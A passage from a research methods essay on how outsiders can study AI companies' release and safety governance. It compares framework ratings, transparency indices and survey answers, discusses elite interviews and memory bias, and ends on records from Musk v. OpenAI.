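The median company in SaferAI's assessment scored 18%, and the lowest, Cohere, scored 8%. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the benchmark explains only part of the low scores.

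The frameworks explain fairly well who makes release decisions but give much less information about who can object. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a model. But seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. OpenAI had one of the highest scores for challenge to management, at 50%, although its framework allows its leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part.

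SaferAI's score for Anthropic applies to a version of the policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can use the published quotations to check whether it scored G42 too generously.

Transparency indices instead measure how much a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, against 100 indicators. These range from the water a company used in training to its protection of whistleblowers. The indicators most relevant to the release question cover the stages of a model's release, risk thresholds and oversight. A company can earn credit for publishing a risk threshold even if the threshold is reckless.

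The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Most did, and the researchers gathered information themselves on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help with the search and checked every item the agents found by hand. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This alone doesn't show that the industry became much more secretive, because the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The additions can't explain why scores fell for companies in both editions, including Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29, but the new indicators might. A firmer sign of declining transparency is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

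The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, has a similar problem. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in transparency, but the researchers' requests helped produce the change the index measured.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses much broader evidence. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports, test results and survey answers on nine companies, and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain and averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

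| Evaluation | What counts as evidence | How it produces a score |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The text of the safety framework | 65 weighted criteria, with a published reason for every score |
| Wan and colleagues | Public information and reports that companies submit | 100 disclosure indicators |
| Future of Life Institute | Company documents, journalism, test results and survey answers | Expert grades, averaged |

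These choices can change the order of companies. Meta beat Google DeepMind 21% to 20% in SaferAI's evaluation because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling and monitoring risks. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the AI Safety Index, which also credits research and testing. SaferAI's result is the better guide to what a company has committed to do. The index gives a better rough view of a company's safety work as a whole, but it is harder to check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

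Agreement between the two evaluations is only partial confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its domain on safety frameworks. The institute's own experts did the grading, but they may never have seen a passage that SaferAI overlooked.

Mistral objected to its last place, telling the news agency AFP that the report's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, and some safeguards, such as monitoring users' conversations, make less sense once a model runs on someone else's computer. That may justify different criteria for such companies, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, since the questions about whistleblowing apply to any employer.

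### What companies say when asked

The Future of Life Institute sent the 35 survey questions for its index to all nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its safety practices may have deteriorated, or the experts may have had less favourable material to read. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so the index partly measures willingness to cooperate with its publisher.

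Fixed answer options make companies comparable, but companies may read the same option differently. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute asked which forms of retaliation each whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibited. OpenAI ticked dismissal, demotion and several others, then explained that its policy forbids retaliation and that the law already treats such acts as retaliation. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the question was about what the policy explicitly prohibits. A researcher who counted the ticks and ignored the comment would overstate how explicit the policy was.

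In the 2026 survey, companies also reported how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said "substantially", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. This order is nearly the reverse of SaferAI's ranking, in which OpenAI and Anthropic scored well above the other two. One explanation is that a framework with few firm commitments is easier to implement in full. Researchers therefore need to check what a framework commits a company to before they interpret a claim that it is "fully implemented".

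Answers that make a company look worse are generally more believable, because the company had a reason not to give them. OpenAI said that outside safety tests took place after it had deployed its model widely within the company. A review before public release would then have come too late to affect that initial internal use. OpenAI also said it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities about a model that exceeds its limit for acceptable risk and is never released. That makes models stopped by a review even harder for outsiders to count.

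Companies also volunteer figures about their operations, and each picks its own measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' figures on how much AI research they delegate to AI agents. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures don't show which company has delegated more, because Anthropic's describes who directs the work and OpenAI's describes the amount of effort. Agents could put in 5.7 days for each human day without leading any of the work.

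### When practice departs from policy

Because document scores measure only what is written, they can be too high as well as too low. SaferAI acknowledges that a company which publishes detailed commitments and ignores them may score better than one that works carefully but publishes little. Outsiders can't reliably tell the two apart without an audit of non-public records.

Research on decoupling suggests that companies may ignore their commitments. In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac published a study of large American companies whose boards had publicly announced share buybacks. The companies' accounts later showed that many had not bought any shares, and this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board. Buybacks are much easier to observe than safety reviews, so AI companies may not fail to follow through at the same rate. But researchers can use the same method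 to study them, by choosing promises that would leave a public trace if kept and checking for that trace.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished this from a second kind of decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A company could hold every review it promised but use tests that fail to detect the danger, and a researcher who only looked for broken promises would miss the problem.

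A researcher can apply the design to releases by listing each commitment, the event that triggers it, and the evidence that should then appear. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which SaferAI cites as a failure to follow through. xAI published a card that August. The original omission doesn't show that xAI skipped the tests or did no internal review.

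Google DeepMind's case is less clear-cut, and the company has given its side. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had. Google DeepMind ticked the answer that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. In its comment, however, it said that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the model card did not mention them. (The published survey prints the same comment about Gemini under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake.)

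Google DeepMind said in its defence that its full safety reports contain more detail, and that under its framework the last "new" flagship model was the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro. Yet when it told the institute that it had fully implemented the framework, it cited the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as describing the tests on "our last release of a new model". The two answers are compatible if "new" has a special meaning in the framework, but then the company's classification of a model determines how much outsiders learn about it. The changes may well have been harmless, but the card left them out, so outsiders have only the company's word for that.

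Comparing a company's promises with its conduct works only for firm commitments. A company that says it "may" delay a risky model can release it immediately without breaking a promise, so researchers will find more violations at companies that make precise promises. Researchers should therefore report how many promises each company made alongside how many it broke, so that companies do not look worse for being precise.

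Companies can also close the gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approached. Some changes may be sensible responses to new evidence, but SaferAI points out that outsiders can't easily tell which unless companies explain them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after Grok 4's release. Anyone who compared Grok 4 only with the final version would have missed this, so researchers should save every version, including drafts, and note which one was in force at each release.

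## Interviews with people inside the companies

Interviews are the main way for outsiders to learn about things that no company publishes. Someone who sat in on a release review, for example, might describe a disagreement among the reviewers, or an executive who promised customers a launch date before the testing finished. Interviews are good for discovering that a practice exists and how people experience it, but bad for measuring how common it is, partly because the people who agree to talk are rarely typical.

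### From recruitment to coding

A researcher who wants to know whether a safety review changed the release of a particular model first needs a sampling frame, a list of potential interviewees. Companies don't usually hand out staff directories, but system cards, technical papers and conference programmes provide many names. These sources over-represent scientists who publish, because product managers and lawyers seldom sign papers, although they may have attended the review. It therefore helps to list the relevant roles, from the testers to the executive who made the final decision, and then look for people who held them.

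Reaching these people often means going through a gatekeeper, such as an executive's assistant or a press officer. Gatekeepers can help a great deal. Solarino and Aguinis (2021), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, mention one who contacted around 60 people on a researcher's behalf. But a company's press office will probably suggest employees it trusts to speak well of the company. Researchers should ask for people by role and record who chose each participant.

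Participants can also recommend colleagues, which researchers call snowball sampling. Referrals can reach people who wouldn't answer a cold email, but participants tend to recommend others who think like them. The interviews then become repetitive, and the researcher may stop too early. Starting several referral chains in different parts of the company reduces this problem, as does asking each participant to recommend someone who would disagree with them.

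Solarino and Aguinis recommend starting with people outside the researcher's own network, who are more likely to challenge the researcher's assumptions, and leaving the most senior people until late in the project. For the release question, that means interviewing testers and reviewers first, so that the researcher knows the dates and the main disagreements before meeting the executive. But the executive may hear about these earlier interviews and prepare an answer or tell staff to stop talking.

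A recording preserves the exact words but can make people cautious. Ma, Seidl and McNulty (2021) advise researchers in *Challenges and practices of interviewing business elites* to watch for signs of discomfort and offer to switch off the recorder. If the participant accepts, the researcher has only notes of what may be the most important part of the conversation.

Participants who check their quotations can catch mistakes and identifying details, but they can also soften what they said. One solution is to agree beforehand that they may correct facts and remove identifying details, and that the researcher will report how many quotations changed in substance.

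Finally, the researcher codes the transcripts by attaching labels to passages, such as "reviewer objected" or "launch date moved", and grouping the labels into themes. Some labels come from the interview questions and others from reading the transcripts. As with company documents, a second person should code some of the material independently.

### What changes with senior people

An elite informant is an interviewee with senior authority or rare knowledge, such as a director, an executive or a head of safety. Solarino and Aguinis reviewed the literature on interviewing such people in business and asked scholars who had recently done such interviews what they found hardest. Of the 37 who gave usable replies, 78% mentioned getting access and 30% mentioned getting honest answers. One researcher in the literature spent nearly two years on phone calls, screening meetings and networking to interview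 two executives at a manufacturer.

Senior people are also used to being in charge, and they may test the interviewer. One law firm partner pointed out that the interviewer had written "Part IIA" of a law instead of "Part 2A". The slip was trivial, but it made the interviewer feel deferential. An interviewer who confused the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in front of OpenAI's head of safety systems would probably feel much the same way.

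Ma and colleagues add that executives know management theory and may give textbook answers. An executive who is asked how the company approves releases can recite the safety framework. Asking about a particular event works better. Before interviewing company directors, McNulty and a colleague spent days reading about decisions the directors had been involved in, so they could steer the conversation away from generalities. For a model release, the researcher might ask why the company launched three weeks after the date it had given customers.

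Empson (2017), in *Elite interviewing in professional organizations*, reports three reasons senior professionals gave for agreeing to be interviewed: curiosity about the topic, a chance to learn what competitors are thinking, and time to reflect. The desire to learn about competitors is probably strong at frontier AI companies, which have few rivals and watch them closely. It also puts confidentiality at risk. Empson warns that an interviewee who asks whether the researcher has heard something before may be trying to find out what a rival said. She refuses to answer by comparing her duty of confidentiality to the interviewee's own duty to clients. A researcher can instead offer participants a report of the combined findings, though with only three or four companies in the study it may be easy to guess who said what.

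Researchers must also choose whether to interview people at many companies or several people at one, and whether to interview each person once or repeatedly. Ma and colleagues explain that a large sample across companies makes it easier to protect anonymity. McNulty and a colleague interviewed 108 non-executive directors of large British companies and were able to publish the full list of participants without revealing who had said what.

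Repeated interviews at one company would be more useful for the release question. In a study of new chief executives, Ma and Seidl conducted an average of 17 interviews at each of eight companies, and spoke to the chief executives six to ten times over two years. They waited until after the first interview to ask whether they could come back. Several chief executives came to value the conversations, and three compared them to therapy. A researcher with similar access to an AI company could ask about the planned launch date before the review and again afterwards, instead of relying on people to remember the original plan.

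### A study of automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. They had invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

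The researchers found seven participants through relevant publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. Recruiting this way may have produced a sample unusually interested in AI risk. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and people who thought so were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

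Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions, with follow-ups where needed. Participants could skip questions, and could withdraw or change their answers for up to 48 hours, until the researchers anonymised the transcript. They could also review their quotations before publication.

One of the two questions about organisations was whether companies would release AI that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it for themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on things like the company's culture.

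The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants said that companies would rather use their limited computing power for their own research than to serve customers. One former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing could do research worth $1 million in salaries. But participants in ten interviews thought that the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release. Safety reviews were not among the main reasons for expecting either secrecy or release, but this is weak evidence about how much reviews matter, because the question was about a hypothetical future model. Asking about the last model each participant had worked on would have been more informative.

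The other question was whether participants and their colleagues discussed these issues at work. All seven current employees of frontier companies said they did so regularly. One was impressed that leaders brought up the risks themselves. Seven independent reports are fairly good evidence that the conversations take place, but not that they affect what the companies do.

Field developed the themes alone, so nobody can calculate how far a second coder would have agreed. For some of the counts, the researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one anonymised transcript at a time. They asked it to classify the participant's position, supply supporting quotations, and use a separate code if the position was unclear. Giving it one transcript at a time keeps earlier interviews from influencing later classifications, but doesn't show that the classifications are right. Researchers who study AI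 companies should tell participants which AI tools will process their words, because an OpenAI employee might not want even an anonymised transcript to go through an Anthropic model.

The counts depend on how the claim is worded. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. The main text reports that half of 20 participants expected companies to keep such models internal. Both numbers may be correct because the abstract's claim is broader, but they give quite different impressions of how much the participants agreed.

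### Review boards without names

Hadley and colleagues protected participants much more strictly in their study of algorithm review boards. They contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. They set quotas of at least three participants from each type of organisation and each sector. They chose technical staff over leaders because they wanted people with practical experience of governance.

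The researchers never collected the names of participants' employers, so even someone who obtained all of their interview notes would not find a list of companies. They asked participants not to share confidential information and planned to destroy the recordings when the project ended. They also paraphrased every quotation, which protects people whose colleagues might recognise a favourite phrase.

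Participants seem to have been able to give useful detail despite these precautions. One in finance said that the board could approve low-risk models almost instantly but took between two weeks and a month to approve complex ones. Another, in health care, said that full approval could take more than a year. But almost everyone struggled to say how they would know whether a board was working. One health-care board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which comes close to answering the release question, while others counted reviews or approvals.

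Confidentiality prevents readers from checking much. They can't compare a participant's account with the company's published policy, or judge whether a paraphrase made a complaint milder or harsher. They can't even be sure how many boards the study found. The two finance boards have the same type of members, scope, way of meeting and decision rule, and the participants who described them reported the same set of other governance practices at their employers. They may have described two similar banks, or they may have been colleagues describing the same board, since the study recruited partly through referrals. In that case, it found seven boards rather than eight.

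The researchers could have solved this by asking an independent colleague to collect the employers' names, check for duplicates, report only the number of distinct organisations, and then destroy the list. This would have created a brief risk of exposure, which may be acceptable in a study of hospitals and banks but less so in one about misconduct at an AI company.

### Finding a practice and counting it

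Suppose 10% of the staff at a large AI company know that executives sometimes approve a release before the safety review finishes. A researcher interviews 20 employees chosen at random. Each has a 90% chance of not knowing, so the chance that at least one of them knows is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Twenty interviews would therefore probably uncover the practice, if people who know about it are willing to disclose it. One detailed account, with a date and the names of those involved, can be enough to show that it exists, once the researcher has checked the account against another source.

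The same interviews would give only a rough estimate of how many people know about the practice. If two of the 20 interviewees described it, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 32%. If nobody mentioned it, the share could still be as high as 14%.

These figures assume random selection, but researchers can't select insiders at random. The table keeps the share of staff who know at 10% and shows how much the chance of discovery changes under other assumptions.

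| The 20 interviews | Chance that someone describes the practice |
|---|---|
| Random staff, all of them candid | 88% |
| Staff who know are half as likely to take part | 66% |
| Random staff, but half of those who know keep quiet | 64% |
| Five groups of four colleagues, where each group knows the same things | 41% |
| Staff who know are twice as likely to take part | 98% |

The last row shows why researchers often choose participants on purpose. Someone looking for a hidden practice should seek out the people most likely to have seen it, such as release managers. But this makes the count even less useful as a measure of frequency. If 12 of 20 release managers know about early approvals, that doesn't mean 60% of the company does. Similarly, 17 participants reported eight review boards to Hadley and colleagues, but that doesn't show that about half of organisations have one.

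### How many interviews are enough

Researchers often stop interviewing when they hear no new themes, a point they call saturation. *How many interviews do I need?* describes an influential test of this idea by Greg Guest and colleagues, who analysed 60 interviews and found 36 themes that came up often. The first six interviews contained 34 of these themes, and the first 12 contained 35. Guest and colleagues concluded that 12 interviews should be enough to understand the common views of a fairly similar group.

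That is reasonable for common views, but governance researchers often want to find things that few people know. If 10% of staff know about a practice, 12 interviews with randomly chosen staff have a 28% chance of missing it. Companies also contain very different groups, and interviews with engineers could reach saturation long before the researcher has spoken to a lawyer.

Published studies follow no standard number of interviews. *How many interviews do I need?* covers 562 interview studies published in six leading management journals between 2010 and 2019. The median number of interviews was 46 and the mean was 60, with a range from two to 682. Research design explained little of this variation, and 84% of the studies did not explicitly justify their number. The median was 59 in the North American journals and 40 in the European ones, which suggests that local expectations, as well as the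 needs of the research, affect the number.

By these standards, a study with 25 interviews is small, and two earlier interview studies on the automation of AI research had only eight and five participants. But the number of interviews means little without knowing who was interviewed. For the release question, six interviews covering every role in one review could be more useful than 60 with research scientists who had no part in it.

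A clear rule for when to stop interviewing is more convincing than a large number of interviews. In a study of working couples, Jennifer Petriglieri and Otilia Obodaru noticed that new themes had stopped emerging by the 40th couple. They interviewed ten more couples to confirm this and then stopped. Researchers can also look for participants who are likely to contradict the findings, as Solarino and Aguinis recommend, especially when they found most of their sample through referrals. If several employees say that safety reviews are a formality, the next interview should be with someone whose product was delayed by a review.

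### Flattering answers, loyalty and grievance

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. An engineer talking to a safety researcher may exaggerate how much safety influenced a launch. Executives also practise impression management, deliberately shaping how others see them and their company. One scholar told Solarino and Aguinis that senior leaders tended to tell the story as largely about themselves, while others remembered it differently.

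Researchers usually guard against embellished answers by asking for specific facts. "What changes did the last safety review require, and who made them?" is harder to answer without an actual example than "Do you take safety reviews seriously?", which invites a yes. Researchers can also challenge an interviewee without sounding hostile by attributing a criticism to someone else, for instance by asking why a newspaper reached a different conclusion. But skilled executives will have prepared for the obvious criticisms, and even honest executives may not know what the engineers changed.

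Interviewees are also more candid when they trust the interviewer. One chief executive told Ma and Seidl that new chief executives have to make changes, at least symbolic ones, for others to take them seriously. Someone trying to make a good impression would be unlikely to volunteer that, so it is more believable than most statements about corporate change. An executive's admission that a safety committee began as a symbolic gesture would be similarly believable.

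Former employees may be more candid. According to one scholar whom Solarino and Aguinis consulted, honest answers are easier to get from executives who have left or retired, and from managers just below the top. But some people may have left an AI company because they lost an argument about safety, and this may affect how they judge every later release. Others remain loyal, or still own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, so someone who left in 2024 can't describe a review process introduced in 2026.

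Asking critics and loyalists about the same specific facts is better than interviewing equal numbers of each and averaging their views, which assumes that their biases are equally strong. If a former safety researcher and a current product manager agree that a review delayed a launch by two weeks, their opposite interests make the claim more credible. Their agreement can still mislead if both learned the story from the same company-wide email, so it is worth asking how each of them knows. If they disagree, the interviewer still needs a document or a third witness.

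### What interviewers should disclose

In 2019, Herman Aguinis and Angelo Solarino examined 52 articles based on elite interviews in the *Strategic Management Journal*. None gave enough detail for another team to replicate the study, even loosely. Aguinis and Solarino proposed 12 criteria for transparency, including how the researchers chose participants, how they handled power imbalances, when they reached saturation, and whether they shared their raw materials.

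Ma and colleagues reject replicability as a standard for this kind of research and care more about whether the interviews are rich and authentic. They have a point, since nobody can repeat an interview with a chief executive who has since resigned, and a different interviewer would have built a different relationship. But much of what Aguinis and Solarino ask for is useful even if nobody repeats the study. For example, a reader who knows that the press office chose half the participants will rightly trust the findings less.

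Researchers can publish most information about their methods without endangering anyone, including their questions, their coding scheme, the number of people who refused, and the share of participants who came through referrals. Field and colleagues published their questions, their consent script and an example of the prompt they gave to Claude. Hadley and colleagues published their interview guide and list of codes.

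Details about individual participants are riskier because readers may be able to combine them to identify someone, which is called deductive disclosure. Solarino and Aguinis point to studies that introduce each quotation by describing where and in what circumstances the person spoke. These descriptions help readers interpret the quotation, but at a frontier company they could also let colleagues identify the speaker. Field and colleagues list participants by role and type of employer, but their appendix also names one participant's university and another's country.

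Field and colleagues told participants that they would delete the anonymised interview transcripts once the research was complete, so nobody will be able to recode them later. Before deleting transcripts, researchers could ask an outside colleague, bound by the same promise of confidentiality, to code a sample and check the published quotations against the transcripts.

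## Early decisions, memory and records made at the time

Interviews work best when the events are recent, but many of the choices that shape how an AI company governs itself are old. Its founders chose a legal form, a board and a way of settling arguments when the company was still very small. Researchers who study those choices have to rely on distant memories and whatever people wrote down at the time. If the two conflict, the written record is usually better evidence of what happened, though not necessarily of why.

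### Why founding choices last

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. When it added a for-profit arm in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control, which is why the board could dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. A few people had therefore decided, before the company had a product to sell, who could remove its chief executive.

James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan studied Silicon Valley start-ups and found that founders' early ideas about managing staff predicted how bureaucratic their companies later became. AI companies' early habits of reviewing models may last in the same way, but testing this would require following several companies from their first years.

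Founding decisions tend to leave few records because the groups making them are small and talk instead of writing memos. Some of the planning for OpenAI, for example, took place over dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park in 2015. Messages can also be lost. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during an antitrust case. Its system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless staff changed a setting.

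People keep records of what seems important at the time, and they often learn only later what was. Researchers who start from today's governance and look for its origins will find the early choices that lasted and miss the ones that founders reversed within a year, which will make founding decisions look more decisive than they were. Listing every early choice that the surviving records mention, including the abandoned ones, helps researchers avoid this mistake.

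### Forgetting, hindsight and self-justification

The three sources of retrospective bias need different remedies. Forgetting is the simplest. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner, 2022) cites an estimate by Bradburn and colleagues that people can't retrieve about 20% of critical details after one year and 60% after five. At that rate, people lose roughly 17% of the remaining details each year. If the rate stayed the same after five years, which is a guess, people in spring 2026 could retrieve about a fifth of the details from autumn 2017. People remember important events better than routine ones, so a founder may vividly recall an argument over control but not know which week it happened.

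Recent memories can also be poor if the work was complicated. *When Are Interviews Good Enough*, a 2014 conference paper, re-analysed interviews with civilian and military staff who had just returned from a reconstruction mission. It suggests that retrospective accounts may quickly become less valid as complexity increases. A release review involving six teams and a dozen tests may be hard to reconstruct even a month later.

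Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the background. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group. The first group gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won.

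In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still couldn't ignore it. He and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

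An interviewer has no equivalent of Fischhoff's first group, because everyone at the company knows what happened next. If a model causes a serious incident after release, a reviewer who had been mildly worried may sincerely remember having expected it. Only a record of the reviewer's opinion written before the release can show how worried they were.

Unlike hindsight bias, self-justification depends on who is speaking. An executive may remember having supported a delay all along, while the head of safety remembers having to fight for it. Interviewing both of them helps because their interests differ. It helps much less with hindsight bias, since they know the outcome and may both exaggerate how predictable it was.

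### Can executives remember their own strategy?

In a study published in 1992, Brian Golden asked hospital chief executives to recall their hospital's strategy from two years earlier, and compared their answers with what they had reported at the time. The strategies came from a standard typology of four, which included seeking out new markets and defending an existing one. Golden had already validated the earlier reports, and 58% of the recollections did not match them. The result was alarming because much management research relied on such recollections.

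In 1997, C. Chet Miller, Laura Cardinal and William Glick re-examined the evidence and argued in the same journal that the measure of strategy was too unreliable to support such a pessimistic conclusion. An executive with a perfect memory might still choose a different type the second time, because none of the four described the hospital very well. They concluded that retrospective reports are usable if the measure is reliable and valid.

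A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this objection could explain. Let executives have perfect memories, but pick the correct type with probability *p* and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. If this applies to both reports, they match with probability:

p² + (1 − p)² / 3

If the earlier reports were all correct and only the later ones contain errors, they match with probability *p*.

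| Chance of picking the correct type | Mismatches if both reports contain errors | Mismatches if only the later report does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 80% | 35% | 20% |
| 60% | 59% | 40% |
| 42% | 71% | 58% |

Unreliable measurement probably explains some of the mismatches Golden found, but not all of them. If both reports were equally unreliable, a fairly poor measure could produce that many mismatches without any forgetting. But Golden had validated the earlier reports. If those were all correct and nobody had forgotten anything, the measure would have had to be so poor that executives picked the right type only 42% of the time when they answered again, compared with 25% for guessing. A measure that poor could hardly have passed validation.

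The dispute established that two reports can disagree for reasons other than faulty memory, and that researchers need to know how reliable a question is before they use it to test recall. It did not produce a general error rate for executives' memories. Neither side's evidence justifies relying on one executive's recollection of something as abstract as a strategy. "Who told you that the launch had moved?" is a better question than "Was the company cautious about releases in 2022?", which has the same weakness as Golden's question.

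Miller and colleagues also recommended letting people decline to answer when they don't remember clearly. A forced answer looks the same in the data as a real memory, so a few missing answers are preferable.

### How to get a better account

It helps to ask what happened before asking why, because someone who starts by explaining that the safety review was decisive may then select the events that fit. *Making Interviews Meaningful* (Langley and Meziani, 2020) describes two techniques that other management researchers use to establish facts. In event tracking, the interviewer takes someone through events step by step. In "courtroom questioning", the interviewer asks who did what at which meeting and avoids asking people to speculate about why things turned out well.

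For the same reason, interviewers should not reveal their theory until the end. But Langley and Meziani warn that an interview limited to facts can produce a thin account and make it harder to build rapport. They also point out that lawyers in court often question witnesses to get a favourable version of events, so the technique's name is a little misleading.

The next step is to date the account against documents. Widner says that a date alone rarely helps people remember, but a reminder of what was happening at the time may. Her team interviewed people about the American military's contribution to the 2014 Ebola response in Liberia. One person, answering a general question, called it irrelevant because the epidemic had ended before the treatment centres were ready. Another was asked about August and September 2014, when the outbreak was escalating, and explained that models had predicted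 over a million infections and that the military's presence had reassured the public. Hindsight tends to hide what people knew when they made a decision, and the dated question produced a better account of it.

Documents can also show that two conflicting memories are both correct. In one of Widner's examples, interviewees disagreed about when Liberia adopted a new system for managing the outbreak. One described work on it in July 2014, and another said that an American official had persuaded the president to support it at a meeting in late August. The archives confirmed that on 10 August the president had appointed someone to run the system, and that the later meeting had also taken place. A good interviewer would ask whether something had gone wrong in between, rather than choose one date. Similarly, if two employees give different dates for the approval of a model, the company may have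 approved it, withdrawn the approval and approved it again.

Seeing a document can distort a person's memory as well as correct it, so it is sensible to let interviewees tell the story unaided before showing them the email or minute, and to keep both versions.

The next step is to interview people on opposite sides of the decision. Widner adds that latecomers may know less about it but also have less reputation to protect. She cites Andrew Bennett's proposal to weigh each statement by the speaker's likely motives, a Bayesian approach that also suits documents. Langley and Meziani would generally prefer ten interviews at each of six organisations to three at each of twenty, so as to have several witnesses to the same events.

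Finally, researchers can interview the same people more than once. Widner recommends this for people who worked through a crisis, because they often remember more between sessions. Their stories may also become more polished, so a detail that first appears in a later interview needs checking.

When researchers interview the same people twice, years apart, the first interview records what those people thought at the time. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A similar study of release decisions could ask reviewers before each launch how likely the review was to delay the model, then ask them two years later what they had expected.

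People who leave the field or lose patience drop out of panels like this, and they may be the ones whose views changed most. An interview can also make participants notice things they hadn't thought about before, so the study itself may cause some of the change in their views.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has revealed an unusually large number of records from a frontier AI company's early years. Musk helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and asked the courts to undo its for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), one central question was whether co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust through their communications with Musk around the time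 OpenAI was formed.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors never got beyond the question of timing, so it would be a mistake to cite the result as a finding that OpenAI kept or broke its founding promises.

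Musk said he would appeal, and asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could. The judge had not granted the request by mid-August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator in July. A separate antitrust case by Musk's companies against OpenAI is due to go to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

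### One decision, then and later

In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed whether to create a for-profit company. Emails that have since become public show that the talks broke down in September over how much control Musk would have. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to keeping it a non-profit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

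That November, Brockman wrote in a private journal that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit. Saying so would have been a lie, he wrote, if they became a B-corp (a for-profit company with a public-benefit purpose) three months later. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

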